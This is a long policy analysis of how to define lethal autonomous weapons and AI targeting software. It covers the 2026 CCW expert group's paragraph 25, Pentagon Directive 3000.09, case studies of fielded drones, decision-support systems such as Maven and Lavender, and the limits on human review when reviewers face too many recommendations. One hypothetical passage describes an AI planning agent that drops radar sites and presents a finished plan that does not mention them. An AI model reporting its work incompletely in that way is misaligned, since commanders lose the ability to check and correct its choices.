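The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted its final report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) by consensus on 4 September 2026. Writing for EJIL: Talk!, Sari quotes the opening sentence of paragraph 25, which contains four elements. A lethal autonomous weapon system:

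- is "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together";
- is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target";
- does so "in a way that results in loss of life";
- and acts "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

The paragraph ends with three subparagraphs. As the Chair and Türkiye's delegate described them shortly before the adoption, (a) separates targets that people have determined from those the system determines, (b) concerns the system's effects, and (c) leaves future understandings open. The Chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, called the whole paragraph a "working characterization". The report is a set of elements for states to consider, not a treaty, and its later paragraphs include requirements for control and human judgement.

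An official must know what belongs to a system before deciding whether it selects targets. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which Sari took to mean parts that a weapon needs in order to work. On that reading, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not be part of the system, because the battery can fire without it. The adopted wording, "operating together", is looser. The Chair told delegates that the meaning was the same, but Sari doubts this. The difference would matter for a missile that only flies to coordinates it is given. The missile does not select a target itself, but if software elsewhere chooses the coordinates and sends them without human involvement, the missile and software together do.

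The group narrowed the wording on identifying targets over time. The Congressional Research Service (2025) quotes a November 2024 draft that covered systems able to "identify and/or select" a target and engage it. By December 2025, the draft in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) required a system to identify, select and engage a target, and the adopted paragraph keeps all three verbs. Suppose an analyst marks twelve vehicles across a province as enemy rocket launchers, and a munition later selects which of them to attack without human input. The 2024 wording would have covered the munition because it selects the target itself. Under the 2026 wording, a government could argue that the munition is outside the category because a person identified the targets.

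If extended, the same argument would leave no weapons in the category, because a person has to specify what a target looks like for every weapon, and someone could call that identification too. The Pentagon's definition avoids this problem by making identification part of selection rather than a separate test.

On 1 September, delegates discussed a proposal to add "with lethal force" to the opening sentence. The automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that Israel and Greece supported it. Belgium feared that the words would exclude weapons that are not inherently lethal or kinetic, such as cyber weapons. Denmark noted that humanitarian law's rules on means and methods of warfare do not mention lethality as a criterion, but it would accept the phrase for the sake of consensus. Norway, Canada and others preferred a Swiss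 suggestion to write only "with force".

The adopted phrase about loss of life is closer to what Israel and Greece wanted, but subparagraph (b) softens it. The Chair explained that the category includes any system with the stated capability whenever someone uses it, so a drone that can kill is still included even if a particular strike destroys only an empty truck. A weapon that can disable equipment but cannot kill anyone seems to be outside paragraph 25, although Directive 3000.09 would apply to it.

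**Capability or purpose.** In the same debate, Israel and Greece wanted to describe components that operate together "to" identify, select and engage, while Britain had proposed "can", with support from Germany, Norway, Canada, Belgium and South Africa, among others. The word "to" would have helped a government argue that a weapon built mainly for some other purpose is not covered. The final text uses "is capable of". According to a United Nations transcript of 4 September, the Chair recorded the understanding that these words govern everything that follows, and that neither the system's design purpose nor its primary function matters. He added that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose and function. A drone designed for scouting is therefore covered if someone has armed it and it can find, choose and kill a target by itself.

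Subparagraph (a) excludes a system when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out an attack have determined the specific target or specific group of targets. Governments argued a good deal about the scope of this exclusion. Brazil worried that it would be used to exempt weapons whose operators had named a target but did not know the circumstances in which the weapon would strike it. It wanted to require that operators also determine the moment of engagement, and later accepted Britain's refinement of "moment" to "circumstances". Israel objected that the human has already made the critical judgement by determining the target. China said that Brazil's original condition would fail to exclude many weapons that are not autonomous, because since the First World War some weapons have reacted passively, without operators controlling the exact moment of engagement. Singapore proposed that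 operators should only have to take the anticipated circumstances into account, since nobody can determine the weather or the enemy's actions.

Norway offered the most concrete reading of "group", which it understood as targets that share an identity because they are together in space and time, such as a convoy of tanks on a particular road. Three enemy soldiers in different parts of the battlefield would not be a group, even if the operator had picked out each of them.

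Under the Chair's shorter recorded understanding, a specific group is one that the people responsible for the attack "have themselves determined", such as a formation they have identified. If they give the system a category and the system determines which objects within it to attack, the exclusion does not apply. This understanding of a specific group is close to the Pentagon's "specific target group", and both use a formation as an example.

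The weight of the Chair's statement is debatable. He asked whether any delegation wanted to respond, and only Türkiye took the floor, saying that it would not be talking about paragraph 25. The group adopted the report later that night. If negotiators turn the paragraph into a treaty, lawyers could cite the statement as part of the treaty's history, but a government that dislikes it can reply that it agreed only to the text, not to the Chair's interpretation. Agreement on the text was also fragile. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the final report "significantly watered down". The transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records Austria complaining, the week after the report's adoption, that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

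### What selecting a target means

The ICRC's definition is simpler than either text's. In a 2026 paper that Sari quotes, the ICRC describes autonomous weapons as ones that "select and engage" one or more targets without human intervention. The definition has no separate test of identification and does not require that anyone die. The ICRC also describes what the weapons do, without using "can" or "capable of", so its wording does not settle how to treat a weapon that could select targets but whose users never let it.

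All three definitions rely on readers knowing what it means to select a target, which Sari argues is less clear than it looks. Selecting means choosing among alternatives by some criteria, and militaries do this in stages. Under NATO doctrine, staff start with a large pool of possible targets and narrow it repeatedly until a commander approves some of them for attack. An autonomous weapon is normally used near the end of this process, after people have decided that, say, enemy armoured vehicles in a certain valley are worth attacking. The weapon then compares what its sensors detect with a profile of such vehicles.

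This leaves two ways to read "selects". If selection includes the human choice of a category as well as the machine's search for a member of it, no existing weapon selects targets entirely by itself. A government could use that reading to deny that it has any autonomous weapons. If selection means only the machine's search, many weapons select targets by themselves, but the definition ignores the human decisions that shaped the search. Sari therefore thinks that the Geneva delegates put too much weight on the connecting words between "identify", "select" and "engage". He would rather examine how the operator and the system divide the work.

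He is right that the division of work is more informative, but the narrower reading is more practical for classification, and both the Pentagon and the Chair in Geneva have in effect adopted it. Neither counts choosing a category as selecting a target, so an official needs to establish only whether a person or the machine chose the particular object or group.

Sari's analysis matters more for the law. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. Sari divides this duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target legally counts as a military objective, and identifying the actual person or object. Before launching Harpy, an Israeli munition that searches for radars, people can decide that enemy air-defence radars are lawful targets, but they cannot establish which radar it will find. Sari concludes that the duty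 continues after activation, until someone or something has identified the actual target.

Sari therefore disagrees with the ICRC, which, on his account, suggests that operators must complete verification before launch. If the ICRC is right about the law and Sari is right about the facts, it is hard to see how anyone could lawfully launch a weapon to search for targets in an area where civilian objects might resemble them. Sari instead asks which parts of verification the machine performs. That makes such weapons easier to defend, but it requires accepting that a machine may carry out part of a legal duty, which the ICRC rejects. An operator who has not finished verifying at launch also cannot finish the proportionality assessment, because an attacker can weigh civilian harm against military advantage only for a target that is a military objective.

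### A tank formation that scatters

Just Security's example of a drone swarm shows how much depends on the word "specific". Aerial reconnaissance detects a particular formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm to destroy it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have broken formation and taken cover.

At launch, the swarm is clearly semi-autonomous under the directive, and paragraph 25 excludes it. Its target, a particular formation of tanks, is one of the Pentagon's examples of a specific target group and matches the Chair's example in Geneva. After the tanks scatter, the classification depends on what the drones do.

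| What the drones do next | Directive 3000.09 | Paragraph 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the same tanks, which a reconnaissance aircraft has tracked throughout | Semi-autonomous | Excluded, because people determined the group |
| Search nearby for tanks that probably came from the formation | Disputable | Disputable, but probably included |
| Search for any tank of that model | Autonomous | Included |
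| Stop, and attack only tanks that an operator then selects | Semi-autonomous | Excluded for that attack |

If a reconnaissance aircraft has kept each tank in view, the drones are still attacking the objects that the commander chose. The tanks have moved, but a semi-autonomous weapon is allowed to track a selected target. Norway might disagree, since its reading required the members of a group to be together in space and time. The Chair's version does not include that condition, and it would be odd if a tank stopped being a human-selected target because it moved away from the others.

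A search for any tank of the same model is also easy to classify. The directive expressly excludes a model of tank from what counts as a specific target group, and under the Chair's understanding the drones work within a category.

The difficult case is a search within, say, two kilometres of the original sighting. The brigade can argue that any tank found there almost certainly belonged to the formation, and can point to the rule on missiles that lock on after launch, which accepts a high probability in place of certainty. This argument is reasonable if the search is short and no other tanks are near. It weakens as the search gets longer or covers more ground, and the Pentagon has set no limit on either time or distance. According to Just Security, such a search arguably breaks the chain of human judgement. That seems the better view, at least once the drones have to work out for themselves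 which tanks were in the original group, because they are then selecting which objects to attack. The same reasoning would probably bring the swarm within paragraph 25, because the people in charge determined a formation that no longer exists and the system is determining its replacement.

The competing Geneva proposals would have treated this search differently. In Israel's view, the commander had already made the critical judgement by choosing the formation. In Brazil's view, the exclusion should not cover a swarm that ends up attacking in circumstances its operators did not determine. Under Singapore's wording, the result would have depended on whether the planners had anticipated that the tanks might scatter, and any competent planner would have anticipated this.

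The directive offers more guidance here than Just Security acknowledges. A weapon that cannot complete its engagement within the intended time and area has to stop or ask the operator for further input. If the commander intended an attack on a formation at a certain place and the formation is gone, the swarm should ask the operator for further input. If its designers gave it a fallback mode for hunting single tanks, and the Pentagon intends to use that mode, the swarm needed senior approval from the beginning. An official therefore needs to know what the drones will do if the target is not at the expected location, and the designers can answer that before anyone buys the swarm.

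The legal problem remains even if the classification is clear. On Sari's account, the duty to verify applies to the actual vehicle under attack. Verifying a formation from the air, as the commander did, does not verify a vehicle that a drone later finds under trees, because that vehicle may not have been in the formation.

### Five weapons

Public evidence about real weapons is limited, and much of it comes from manufacturers and governments at war. The reported facts support the classifications below.

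| Weapon | Who chooses the target, as reported | Directive 3000.09 | Paragraph 25 | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | The munition, among radars in an area | Autonomous | Included | Whether homing on a signal counts as identifying |
| Altius 600 and 700 | The drone proposes, an operator decides | Semi-autonomous as used | Excluded as used | Whether the limit is in the software or only in the orders |
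| Kargu-2 | Disputed | Depends on the facts | Depends on the facts | What the operator did before the link ended |
| Spiderweb drones | Operators chose target groups | Semi-autonomous | Excluded | What the drones could have done without operators |
| V2U | The munition | Autonomous | Included | The account comes from Ukrainian intelligence |

**Harpy** is the clearest case. People choose a type of target and an area, but neither choice specifies a particular group of targets. Sari lists it beside the Phalanx, but Harpy searches for targets to attack and does not defend a base or ship, so an American version would not qualify for the exemptions for defensive weapons. Under paragraph 25, it can find and attack a radar by itself, and the strike can kill the radar's crew. It would be hard to justify excluding Harpy because homing on a radio signal is too simple to count as identifying anything,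 since that would exclude the crudest autonomous weapons and keep the more discriminating ones. Harpy's classification can still change with its use. If the people launching it have located one radar and no others are in range, the case resembles a missile that locks on to a selected target after launch.

**Altius**, Anduril's drone, can recognise and track targets and join "hunter-killer" swarms under one operator, according to Just Security. Anduril's chief executive has said that the operator must decide on each engagement. If so, the drone is semi-autonomous, because the directive lets such a weapon point out possible targets as long as an operator controls the decision to select them. The operator's decision is also an intervention under paragraph 25. Neither result depends on the quality of that decision. An operator who approves in one second based on a label has selected the target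 just as much as one who studies the video for ten minutes.

**Kargu-2** is a Turkish attack drone made by STM. Just Security describes a 2021 UN Security Council report on its potential use in Libya against supply convoys and retreating fighters, without a data link between operator and munition. Some analysts concluded that it had acted fully autonomously. STM disputes this and states that a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes from beginning to end. Without a data link, nobody could have supervised the drone at the moment of the attack, but an operator might have selected a vehicle earlier and let the drone follow it, as with the Switchblade. If the operator only launched it towards an area, the drone was autonomous under both texts. Choosing between these accounts would require control records from the flights.

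The drones of **Operation Spiderweb** attacked airfields deep inside Russia, and Ukrainian operators chose the final target groups. The drones could rank targets, but the directive expressly allows a semi-autonomous weapon to prioritise selected targets. Aircraft parked together on one airfield are clearly a discrete group, so a drone that lost its link and chose one bomber from that group would still be semi-autonomous. It would be autonomous if it could leave the group to look for aircraft elsewhere and Ukraine meant to use it that way. Nothing in Just Security's account suggests that this happened.

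The **V2U** is a Russian loitering munition that appeared in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and Just Security writes that it can reportedly use AI to perceive, select and engage targets without operator involvement. If so, it meets both definitions. But the description comes from one side in the war, and it covers what the munition can do, not how often Russian crews let it choose its own targets or whether they usually assign one before launch.

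Another set of drones provides better evidence of autonomous use. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut in 2024 in which ten drones killed at least two soldiers. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that AI identified the targets and that "we just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area. If the account is accurate, these drones were autonomous under both texts, because the operators chose only the area and not the targets. A drone maker has a commercial reason to exaggerate, though bluntly admitting to killing everything in an area would be an unusual way to advertise. Castellanos-Jankiewicz believes that these were probably the first people killed by autonomous drones, which implies that the earlier reports about Kargu-2 in Libya are unproven.

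### When abilities and orders give different answers

Suppose that Altius's software can complete an attack alone and that only the user's manual tells operators to approve each strike. The Pentagon would treat it as semi-autonomous because its users intend it to attack only what an operator has selected. Under the opening sentence of paragraph 25 of the Geneva text, it is a lethal autonomous weapon system because it can act alone. But subparagraph (a) excludes it when an operator determines the specific target. That exception depends on how the weapon is used, even though the Chair insists that capability governs.

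One possible reading is that the exception applies to individual attacks rather than to the weapon as a whole. A drone in a warehouse is in the category because of its capability alone, since nobody is planning an attack with it and so nobody has determined a target. Once a crew sends it against a particular tank, the exception applies to that attack. On this reading, a rule about developing or stockpiling weapons would depend on what the weapons can do, while a rule about attacking with them would depend on how they are used. The Chair's statement is compatible with this, but he did not spell it out, and a government that wants its drones excluded from the category will prefer to apply the exception to the whole weapon.

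There are good reasons to judge a weapon by what it can do rather than by the orders governing its use. An inspector can, at least in principle, test what a drone does when nobody sends it commands. Orders are usually secret, and a commander can change them within hours. Commanders are most tempted to do so when an enemy jams the radio link, because the operator can no longer approve anything and they must either let the drone select and engage targets itself or lose it.

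The main argument against a capability test is that it covers too much. A missile that can recognise tanks would count as a lethal autonomous weapon even if an army had only ever fired it at tanks its soldiers had picked. Sari adds that, read literally, the Geneva text might include individual sensors and pieces of software because they can contribute to an autonomous attack. A test based on use avoids both results, though outsiders can seldom check how a weapon is used. It also fits the law better, since the rules on distinction and proportionality apply to actual attacks.

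An official classifying a weapon should therefore record what it can do without an operator and what prevents it from doing so, distinguishing technical locks from instructions. A drone whose warhead will not arm without an operator's signal cannot engage alone unless someone alters it. If the crew is holding the drone back only because of an instruction, it can already engage alone.

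## Deciding when targeting software counts

If a program picks the coordinates for a missile and a person presses a key to send them, both the Pentagon's directive and the Geneva text treat the target as a human choice, no matter how little the person knew about it. Anyone classifying targeting software therefore has to look at what the program decided before the person pressed the key.

### From sensor data to an order

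Armed forces have used decision-support software since the 1970s. Early programs relied on elaborate decision trees, as Wood and colleagues recount, while newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) distinguishes programs that describe (by flagging an object, for example), programs that predict (where enemy troops will move) and programs that recommend (a target to attack). One program can do all three, and some software covers the whole route from sensor to strike.

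| Step | What the software does | What a person can decide | What the software has settled by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuse | Combines video, satellite images, radar tracks and intercepted messages on one map | Which sources to admit | Which reports concern the same object |
| Detect | Marks objects that resemble a type it has learned | Whether a mark is correct | Which objects get no mark and probably no further attention |
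| Score and rank | Gives each object or person a number and sorts them | Where to set the cut-off, and whether to nominate a target | Which features count as suspicious, and how much |
| Match | Lists available weapons by range, fuel and time to strike | Which weapon to use, if any | Which options appear, and in what order |
| Order | Fills in the target's details and sends them to a weapon or its crew | Whether to send the order | The location and description that the crew receives |

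Much of the choosing happens during scoring. Suppose a model marks 400 vehicles and scores each from 0 to 100 by its resemblance to a rocket launcher. An officer might see 20 vehicles with a cut-off of 80, but 90 vehicles with a cut-off of 60. The officer can reject any vehicle on the list, but whoever set the cut-off decided whether the list would include the 70 vehicles that scored between 60 and 80.

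Lavender, an Israeli database of people, is the best-known example of scoring. According to Wood and colleagues, it combines patterns of phone calls, message metadata, social-media connections and frequent changes of residence into a risk score for each person, and flags the people with the highest scores for possible lethal action. Most public information about it comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. If the analysts' account is right, the choice of features matters a great deal, because civilians fleeing bombardment also change residence often.

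A score can also mislead because of how it is calculated. A naive Bayes classifier combines evidence from several variables as if they were independent. Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* calls that assumption untenable for an object's speed, altitude and heading. An aircraft coming in to land, for instance, is both low and slow, and the classifier would count that one manoeuvre as two separate pieces of evidence.

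Some human decisions come much earlier than the table suggests. Blanchard and Bruun point out that developers may have to choose general target types while designing the software, so an engineer can shape an officer's shortlist years before a war. The Modern War Institute article recommends that doctrine specify the points at which people intervene, which would at least let an inspector check whether they did.

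A person can also choose the target and leave the timing to software. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly tracks mobile phones and alerts its operators when someone they have already chosen reaches a given place. If someone else is carrying the phone, the earlier human decision does not protect that person.

### Treating the software as a weapon

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande want the Pentagon to include such software in its definition of an autonomous weapon system. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), they propose that the term should cover any agent that, after someone has switched it on, can choose targets and attack them with no operator stepping in. The agent may be inside a munition, or it may be "the software that commands one and directs the force".

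"Defining Autonomous and Autonomy-Enabling Military AI" argues that applying its definition to targeting software follows the logic of Directive 3000.09, which already defines autonomy by function rather than physical form. In practice, the paper says, people still read the directive as a rule about drones and munitions. If a program combines the sensor feeds, picks the target and assigns a drone to it, the drone only carries out the program's decision, so reviewing the drone alone misses the software that chose the target. The paper cites as support NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum that ordered the directive's revision. The memorandum places accountability at every level of command and requires that people be able to monitor and correct the AI systems themselves, not only the munitions those systems direct.

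Bondar and Mande mainly want the United States to build this software faster, because they expect future battles to produce more data and require faster decisions than human operators can handle. They see a wider definition as a way to bring the software under the testing and accountability that the military needs in order to use it. Someone who wanted to restrict the software could adopt the same definition.

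Their proposal has a flaw that affects nearly all the software now in use. After giving the definition, they add that the directive would cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". This wording is far broader because it omits the condition about human intervention. A program that recommends a target to an officer, who then decides, fits this wording but not the definition.

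### Delta and Maven under the proposal

Delta is Ukraine's battlefield management software. Volunteers began it in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in Donbas. Developers added applications as the war required them, including tools that keep drones out of each other's way, identify friendly forces, stream live video with AI analysis and send secure messages. Delta takes in data from drones, commercial satellites, acoustic detectors, electronic-warfare sensors, allied intelligence and civilians who report sightings through a chatbot.

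Delta falls outside Bondar and Mande's definition, based on their description of a typical drone strike. A pilot flies each drone, an operator watches the sensor feeds, an engineer prepares the payload and a commander decides whether to engage. Delta gives these people information but does not select and engage targets. Under the broader wording, Delta's video analysis would count because it can lead to a kill, and its map arguably would too.

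Maven Smart System began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts. It now combines data from many sources and recommends possible moves. Klare reports that adding Anthropic's model Claude in late 2024 let commanders generate target lists by criteria such as "radar station". In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg moved to make Maven a program of record, which gives it stable funding. Every US combatant command already used it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

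Maven plays a larger part in choosing targets than Delta's map does, but a user still picks the object and orders the strike, so it does not meet the definition either. Bondar and Mande also see it as software for intelligence and targeting, not as a system that plans missions and directs thousands of drones in real time. They predict that such software will "soon" select and engage without an operator. Their definition is therefore mostly meant for later systems, while the broader wording covers current ones.

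This result is less certain than it looks, because the definition covers what an agent can do, not only what its users let it do. The American Patriot missile-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does so itself. Blanchard and Bruun use Patriot to argue that the same equipment can be decision support in one configuration and an autonomous weapon in another. They suggest examining whether the software connects to a weapon, who must authorise its actions and under what conditions. Public accounts describe a person ordering each strike through Maven, but they do not establish whether the software could pass a nominated target to a weapon if someone removed that step. Under a capability test, Maven's classification would depend on whether it could.

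### The case for leaving advice alone

Many officers would reject the broader wording because they do not regard advice as a weapon. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the coalition's air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the most important question is whether AI supports or controls the kill chain. In the same article, Votel favours using AI to help select targets because it can search huge amounts of data much faster than people.

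The two kinds of system also cause harm in different ways. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something stops it, whereas a decision-support program that makes the same mistake does no harm until a person believes it and acts. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the two need different safeguards. Those for a weapon include limits on target types, area and duration, and a way to switch it off. Users of decision support need to be able to challenge, correct or disregard an output, since an off switch does little good if the officer sees no reason to use it.

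Another reason for caution is that calling the software a weapon might encourage officers to blame it for strikes they approved. But they would still be answerable for those strikes, just as a pilot is responsible for a bomb, and Bondar and Mande want more accountability at each level of command.

The broad category would also include a lot of software that nobody needs to treat as a weapon. Armed forces use decision support for supplies, maintenance, forecasting and wargames, and *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes untapped uses for AI outside targeting. A program that allocates shells among artillery batteries contributes to destruction, but if senior officials had to review it as they review autonomous weapons, they would have less time for programs that identify people to attack.

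These objections defeat the broader wording but leave the definition mostly intact, because a map or a supply program does not select and engage anything. Deptula's distinction is also less clear in intermediate cases than at the extremes. Software that narrows 400 vehicles to 20 controls the shortlist even though it does not control the strike, so "supporting" understates its role.

### Regulating particular kinds of software

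Wood and colleagues object to broad categories for a different reason. They want rules to specify the particular system, its task and its role in a decision, which may be to advise, to recommend or to carry the decision out. They compare two products for processing intelligence. Clearview AI identifies faces by comparing them with what the company says are 10 billion images, so regulators should worry about false matches and bias. Primer's software translates and summarises intercepted speech, and might flag a harmless local expression as suspicious, an error that a test of facial recognition would not detect.

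"Defining Autonomous and Autonomy-Enabling Military AI" treats target nomination as especially serious because it lets people hand over the decision about who might live or die. But it acknowledges that an intelligence program can make the same mistake as a nominating program and be just as inaccurate. The two differ only in the significance of their output. If an intelligence program leads analysts to mislabel a bus as a troop carrier, an officer may attack the bus, just as if a nominating program had recommended it as a target.

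For testing, Wood and colleagues' approach is clearly better than a single standard for "military AI". A regulator could examine Delta's video analysis without treating its messaging service as a weapon, and could test Maven's image labels separately from its target lists. But commercial products combine tasks. Palantir's MetaConstellation fuses sensor data, detects objects, alerts users when conditions they set are met, and answers questions in plain English. Wood and colleagues discuss it as intelligence processing, but they also expect its recommendations and alerts to contribute to strikes. A regulator would have to classify each function, and repeat the classification when an update added one.

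A list of named systems also leaves out any system developed after the list is written. Wood and colleagues partly accept this point, since they allow that law may need an umbrella term, even an imperfect one, to set its scope. A workable rule could use a general description to define which software it covers and specific tests for each function.

### A separate class for software that shapes decisions

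The general description does not have to call the software a weapon. Opinio Juris' *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making* (2024) argues that attention to autonomous weapons has overshadowed other military uses of AI, including targeting support. Blanchard and Bruun write that governments could add decision support to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or do nothing specific. They think the similarities and differences between decision support and autonomous weapons could justify any of these options, and they recommend that states consider whether they need a dedicated process.

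A separate class could rest on the software's effect on human decisions. A drafter might include a program if:

- it singles out or ranks particular people or objects for attack, or recommends how to attack them;
- a person who authorises force relies on its output;
- it determines which evidence or alternatives that person sees.

The last condition is the reason for having the class. Blanchard and Bruun write that filtering software spares its users from going through intelligence by hand, so they can concentrate on harder thinking. This is a real benefit, but it also means that the officer may never read the material in which a mistake would have been visible.

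| Software | Bondar and Mande's definition | Their broader wording | Separate class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A map of friendly and enemy positions | Not covered | Arguably covered | Not covered unless it ranks targets |
| A forecast of ammunition needs | Not covered | Arguably covered | Not covered |
| Maven, when it lists radar sites and an officer orders each strike | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
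| A program that picks targets and sends drones to attack them with no approval | Covered | Covered | Not covered, because it belongs with autonomous weapons |

An armed force could try to keep its software out of the class by calling a ranked list "situational awareness". An inspector should therefore look at how officers use the list, especially whether strikes regularly start from it. Not everything in the class is dangerous. If an officer receives a recommendation with the original video and has time to watch it and reject the target, meaningful review remains likely, so the software belongs in the class but is not autonomy-enabling.

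### The Geneva drafts and legal weapons reviews

The Geneva negotiators never created such a class, but one phrase in their drafts seemed to point towards software. Reaching Critical Will records that the Chair added "functionally" before the 2026 session, so the December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS describes a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components.

Software can be a technological component. A program that sends coordinates straight to a missile's guidance system is functionally integrated with the missile, while one that produces a list for an officer to read the next morning probably is not. Maven is somewhere in between, since its users can order a strike from the same interface that displays the target.

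Integrated or not, though, Maven falls outside the draft because its users pick a target and order the strike. The draft covers only combinations that identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening "in the execution of these tasks". Having a human set the parameters is not enough to exclude a system. If an officer asked for all radar stations in a province, the draft would cover a network that attacked them without further approval, but not one that needed the officer to approve each station. The wording adopted in September loosens the link between components but keeps the condition about human intervention, so it probably gives the same results.

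The draft's call for states to reduce automation bias applies only to lethal autonomous weapons. It leaves out software whose recommendations an officer approves, where the problem is at least as serious.

Legal weapons reviews may apply more broadly. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to determine whether using a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances. A ministry could treat a program that nominates targets as a means of warfare, or treat the practice of attacking from machine-made lists as a method. Another ministry could argue that the program only informs people, as a map does. The September wording could help settle this, as EJIL: Talk! suggests, but only for software that counts as part of a weapon system.

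The broader reading of Article 36 makes more sense for software that nominates targets, because the software's errors can determine what a lawful weapon hits. A review could usefully set conditions, such as permitted target types and the evidence officers must see, even though it would seldom conclude that a ranking program is unlawful in every circumstance.

Reviewers would also have to reassess the software after it changes. A clause in the December draft calls for states to review modifications that significantly affect how a lethal autonomous weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. If the clause applied to decision support, adding a language model that generates target lists would be such a modification. A defence ministry can apply the clause to its own targeting software without waiting for a treaty.

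### New US doctrine and planning agents

The Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine in April 2026 that allows AI a larger role in designating targets, according to Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, which relays Bloomberg's June report on internal documents. *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), Life.ru's Russian summary of the same report, says the doctrine allows for a shift from tools whose operators always decide to systems that initiate actions while people watch. The doctrine reportedly also states that the speed of future wars and rivals' progress in AI may require fully autonomous systems.

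Life.ru receives funding from a Russian ministry and is summarising an American document second-hand, so its exact wording is not very reliable. It also reports a Pentagon official's statement that the tools now in use do not select and engage targets on their own, and that commanders keep control of every decision. Even if this is true of Maven, it remains unclear how much Maven's rankings influence those decisions.

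If the summary is accurate, the software is expected to change category under the doctrine. Bondar and Mande's definition would cover software that initiates attacks while people only watch. The Pentagon's directive would also cover it, as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, but only if officials treat the software and the munitions it commands as one weapon system.

Language-model agents could bring that change about gradually. An agent works towards a goal in several steps and can use other programs. Scale AI, an American company, promotes "agentic warfare", in which agents "plan, test, and execute, multi-step actions" and propose courses of action to commanders. Just Security finds it unclear where this would fall under the directive. The Nation (2026) reports that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy has seven "Pace-Setting Projects". Fudan University lists "Agent Network" among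 them, but the name alone does not show what its agents may do.

Evidence of agents in actual targeting is thinner. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* also cites the reports of Claude's use inside Maven during the war with Iran. Those reports are evidence that a language model aided targeting, but not that it planned or acted in several steps by itself. Blanchard and Bruun mention an American start-up that advertised a chatbot for choosing which munition to use against a target. In a headline about the advertisement, The Intercept called the chatbot's advice on airstrikes "worthless".

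AI agents make the human decision points harder to find. If a commander asks an agent for a plan to disable the air defences in a valley, it might search a database for radar sites, drop some because the images are old, request damage estimates, match weapons to the remaining sites and draft the orders. The commander sees only the finished plan, which may not mention the dropped sites. A person could check the work after each step, but nobody will unless the designers make the agent stop there.

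An agent that can only draft orders counts as decision support. If it can also send them to weapons without approval, it meets Bondar and Mande's definition of an autonomous weapon system. The difference may be a single software permission, so the official classifying the agent needs a list of the programs it can operate and the people who can change its access.

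## Testing whether there is time for review

An officer who must approve every strike may still have no time to check any of them. An official has to test for two possible causes, high throughput and short latency. Throughput is the number of decisions each reviewer must make per hour. Latency here means the time from when a reviewer receives a recommendation until the system acts or the chance to attack passes.

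### The throughput test

If *m* reviewers receive *n* recommendations an hour, they have 60*m* minutes of working time between them, so they can spend an average of at most 60*m*/*n* minutes on each recommendation. Ten reviewers who receive 400 recommendations an hour have 1.5 minutes for each. If an adequate check takes 15 minutes, one reviewer can do four an hour, so the unit must either have 100 reviewers or reduce the recommendations to 40 an hour.

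The result is an upper limit because nobody reviews for 60 minutes in every hour. If briefings and breaks take up a quarter of the time, the ten reviewers have just over a minute for each recommendation. Recommendations can also arrive in bursts that don't show up in an average. A unit with 100 reviewers can just keep up with 400 recommendations an hour, but if 600 arrive in one hour, 200 are left waiting, and the unit can catch up only if the flow later falls below 400. The official should therefore run the test on the busiest hour.

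The time needed for a proper check is the hardest number to establish. A radar on a bare hill takes less time to check than a flat in an occupied building, so each type of target needs its own figure, preferably from timed exercises. The 15 minutes used here is only an illustration. Poor data makes checks longer, because a reviewer who cannot trust the inputs has to look for other evidence. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

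### What gives way

In the example, the ten reviewers can properly check 40 recommendations an hour, but 400 arrive. If they let the other 360 wait, the backlog would be 2,880 after an eight-hour shift. A backlog harms no civilians as long as nobody attacks a target before the recommendation is checked, but the information gets older and mobile targets leave, so commanders will press for faster answers.

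The reviewers could instead shorten every check to 1.5 minutes. They would probably keep whatever is quickest to confirm, such as whether the coordinates match the label, and drop the search for contrary evidence.

The reviewers could also check a random sample. If 10 percent of the recommendations were wrong, there would be 40 errors an hour. A sample of 40 recommendations from that hour would contain about four of them, and the other 36 would go through even if the reviewers never made a mistake. Sampling is a good way to estimate how often a program is wrong, but it does not protect people whose files are outside the sample.

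The last possibility is approval by default, in which the attack goes ahead because nobody objected.

### Consent and veto

A consent rule requires a human to approve each attack (a human "in the loop"), while a veto rule lets an attack go ahead unless a human stops it (a human "on the loop"). If the ten reviewers spend 15 minutes on each check, at most 40 attacks an hour go ahead under a consent rule. With the same staff and software, a veto rule allows up to 360 more an hour without a proper check.

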